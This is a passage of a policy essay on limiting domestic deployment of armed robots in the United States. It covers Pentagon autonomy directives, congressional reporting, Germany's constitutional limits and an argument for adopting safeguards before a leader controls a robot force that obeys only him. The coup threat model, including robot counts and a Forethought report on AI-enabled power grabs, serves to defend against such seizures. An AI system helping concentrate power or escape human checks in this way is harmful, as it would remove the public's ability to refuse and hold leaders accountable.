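The Pentagon can also change the directive without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 Trump gave it 90 days to issue an update and told it to review the directive every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Trump's aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week later Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and civilians if the update shortened testing or weakened human judgment. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. A revision could also tighten the rules. CSIS wants the definition of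 an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that finds a target and chooses how to attack it, which could bring more systems under review.

Pentagon officials don't always follow the department's existing AI guidelines. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, questioned officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent the department. However, the office that helps teach the principles was also short-staffed, with only three of its ten posts filled.

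A president who wanted to avoid the rules on soldiers might turn to the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the border and immigration agencies. In September 2026 the department gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including the bans on particular uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the exceptions must still be consistent with the law. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, says that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule".

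Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence budget law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The law for 2025 adds yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. These provisions could give lawmakers some warning, but they don't stop the Pentagon from doing anything.

Two Democratic bills would go further. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March 2026, would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation. Senator Richard Blumenthal's reform of the Insurrection Act, from June 2025, would end a deployment after seven days unless Congress approved it. Neither has become law, and neither would restrict where the army keeps its robots.

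### Germany's stricter rules

Article 87a of Germany's constitution allows the government to use the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. If the state or its democratic order is in imminent danger and the police cannot cope, soldiers may protect civilian property and fight organised rebels who have military weapons. Either chamber of parliament can end such a deployment. To do the same in the United States, both houses of Congress would have to pass a law, probably with enough votes to override a veto.

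The constitution has a separate exception for natural disasters and grave accidents. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that danger from a crowd of demonstrators does not fall under this exception.

Germans wrote these rules after seeing what looser ones could allow. Under the constitution of 1919, the president could use the army and suspend basic rights if he thought public order was in danger. In July 1932, President Paul von Hindenburg and Chancellor Franz von Papen used this power to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, and put Berlin under military command. Prussia had tens of thousands of police officers, but its leaders did not order them to resist. From August 1934, soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler personally, which is about as close as a human army can come to singular loyalty. West Germany added its exceptions for internal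 unrest in 1968, after years of protest against giving the government any emergency powers.

Article 87a refers to the armed forces, not to soldiers, so it would probably cover the army's robots but not the police's. No chancellor has seriously tried to break it, so nobody knows how well it would hold against one who did. Technology is already putting some pressure on the limits. After drones closed Munich airport in October 2025, the government moved to let the army shoot down drones over Germany.

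### Emergencies and foreign rivals

In an emergency, judges have to decide before they know the facts. The appeals court accepted Trump's grounds for the Los Angeles deployment in June 2025 and found 16 months later that no honest judgment could support his claim of a rebellion. Another panel sided with him over Portland, relying partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false.

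While the courts deliberated, troops already on the streets of Los Angeles stayed there for six months, and troops not yet on the streets of Chicago were kept off them for two and a half. A placement law could likewise keep robots in their depots until a court or Congress agreed to release them. A president who wanted to use them would then have to press the judges for a quick ruling, and would gain nothing by prolonging the case. He might still get his way by misleading the judges about the facts.

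Rivalry with other countries would strain a limit for longer. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build robots and supply them to the whole military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* presents it as part of a shift to cheaper weapons, at a time of disputes with China over AI. Fear of Russia has already led five countries to leave the mine treaty. A limit on where the army places its robots might survive such fears better, since the army could still send them abroad.

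But a foreign enemy can also attack at home. In June 2025 lorries carried hidden Ukrainian drones deep into Russia, where the drones hit bombers at several air bases. A government that fears a similar attack will want armed interceptors around its bases, ports and cities. Lawmakers could make an exception for machines that attack only aircraft, but a drone that can ram another drone can probably ram a person too, so inspectors would need to check the machines' software as well as count them.

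### Why the date of a limit matters

Some people argue that a limit is useful only if a country adopts it before it has a robot force. The argument goes like this:

1. A court has no troops of its own. Its ruling restrains a president because officials and soldiers expect to follow it, and expect others to do the same.
2. Elections and protests also work through people. Officials have to hand over power to the winner, and a crowd can persuade the police to hold back.
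3. While a president needs thousands of people to use force, he risks being disobeyed if he defies a court or an election.
4. A robot force that obeys only him removes much of that risk.
5. If Congress passes a limit after that, he can ignore it. He may also be able to prevent Congress from voting.
6. So the limit has to come first.

Trump's withdrawals fit the third step, although he may have obeyed the courts for other reasons, such as avoiding the political damage of defying them. The fourth step is untested because no robot force exists. Davidson and his co-authors reach the same conclusion about timing in Forethought's report, where they write that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

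A rough calculation shows how early lawmakers might have to start. If *D* is the number of robots that would be dangerous, *t* the time it takes to pass a law and set up inspections, and *h* the time in which the number of robots doubles, they have to begin when the country has

D / 2^(t/h)

robots. Suppose that 10,000 are dangerous and the law and inspections take three years. If the number doubles every year, lawmakers have to start at 1,250 robots. If it doubles every six months, they have to start at about 160. Growth that fast is possible in wartime, since Ukraine planned to acquire ground robots in early 2026 at four times its average rate in 2025.

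With 160 armed robots in the country, most people would never have seen one outside a video, so voters would be less likely to see the danger in time.

The argument also counts against early laws. If a president with a robot force can ignore a law that Congress passes in 2040, he can also ignore one passed in 2028, such as a ban on using robots in cities. An early law helps only if it changes something he cannot quickly undo, such as how many robots exist, where their ammunition is, who can switch them on or whether the country still has a large human army.

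Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on his way to seizing power. They reply that one person can't remove all of them, especially if some are built into the technology. A leader may also not consider a coup unless he sees a clear opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined plotter could defeat might prevent some attempts.

### Keeping the power to refuse

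The fourth step assumes that the robots obey one person. If the law divided command among many officials and bought the robots from several suppliers, people could still refuse to take part even with no soldiers left, and there would be someone to carry out a court's ruling.

The troops in Washington show how divided command can work. Congress could give the country's patrol robots to the state Guards, so that a president who wanted more of them in the capital would have to ask governors. Congress would also have to change the laws that let him take the Guard into federal service, because otherwise he could take the robots with it.

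Dividing the robots among 50 governors gives limited protection against a coup by the president, because many governors will belong to his party. If 26 do and all of them help him, 1,000 robots per state would give him 26,000, far more than the 10,000 that might be enough for a coup. Keeping him below 10,000 would require a limit of 384 robots per state. The risk depends on the total number of robots his allies hold, which changes with every election.

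Buying from several suppliers would not by itself give any of them the power to stop a president. A robot maker would have no more control over a finished machine than Anthropic had over Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. To keep a veto, suppliers would have to build in a software licence that expires unless they renew it. Generals would object that an enemy could cut the robots off during a war. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring renewal only for robots inside the country. It would have to decide this before the army bought them, because adding the licence later would need the cooperation of whoever commanded the force.
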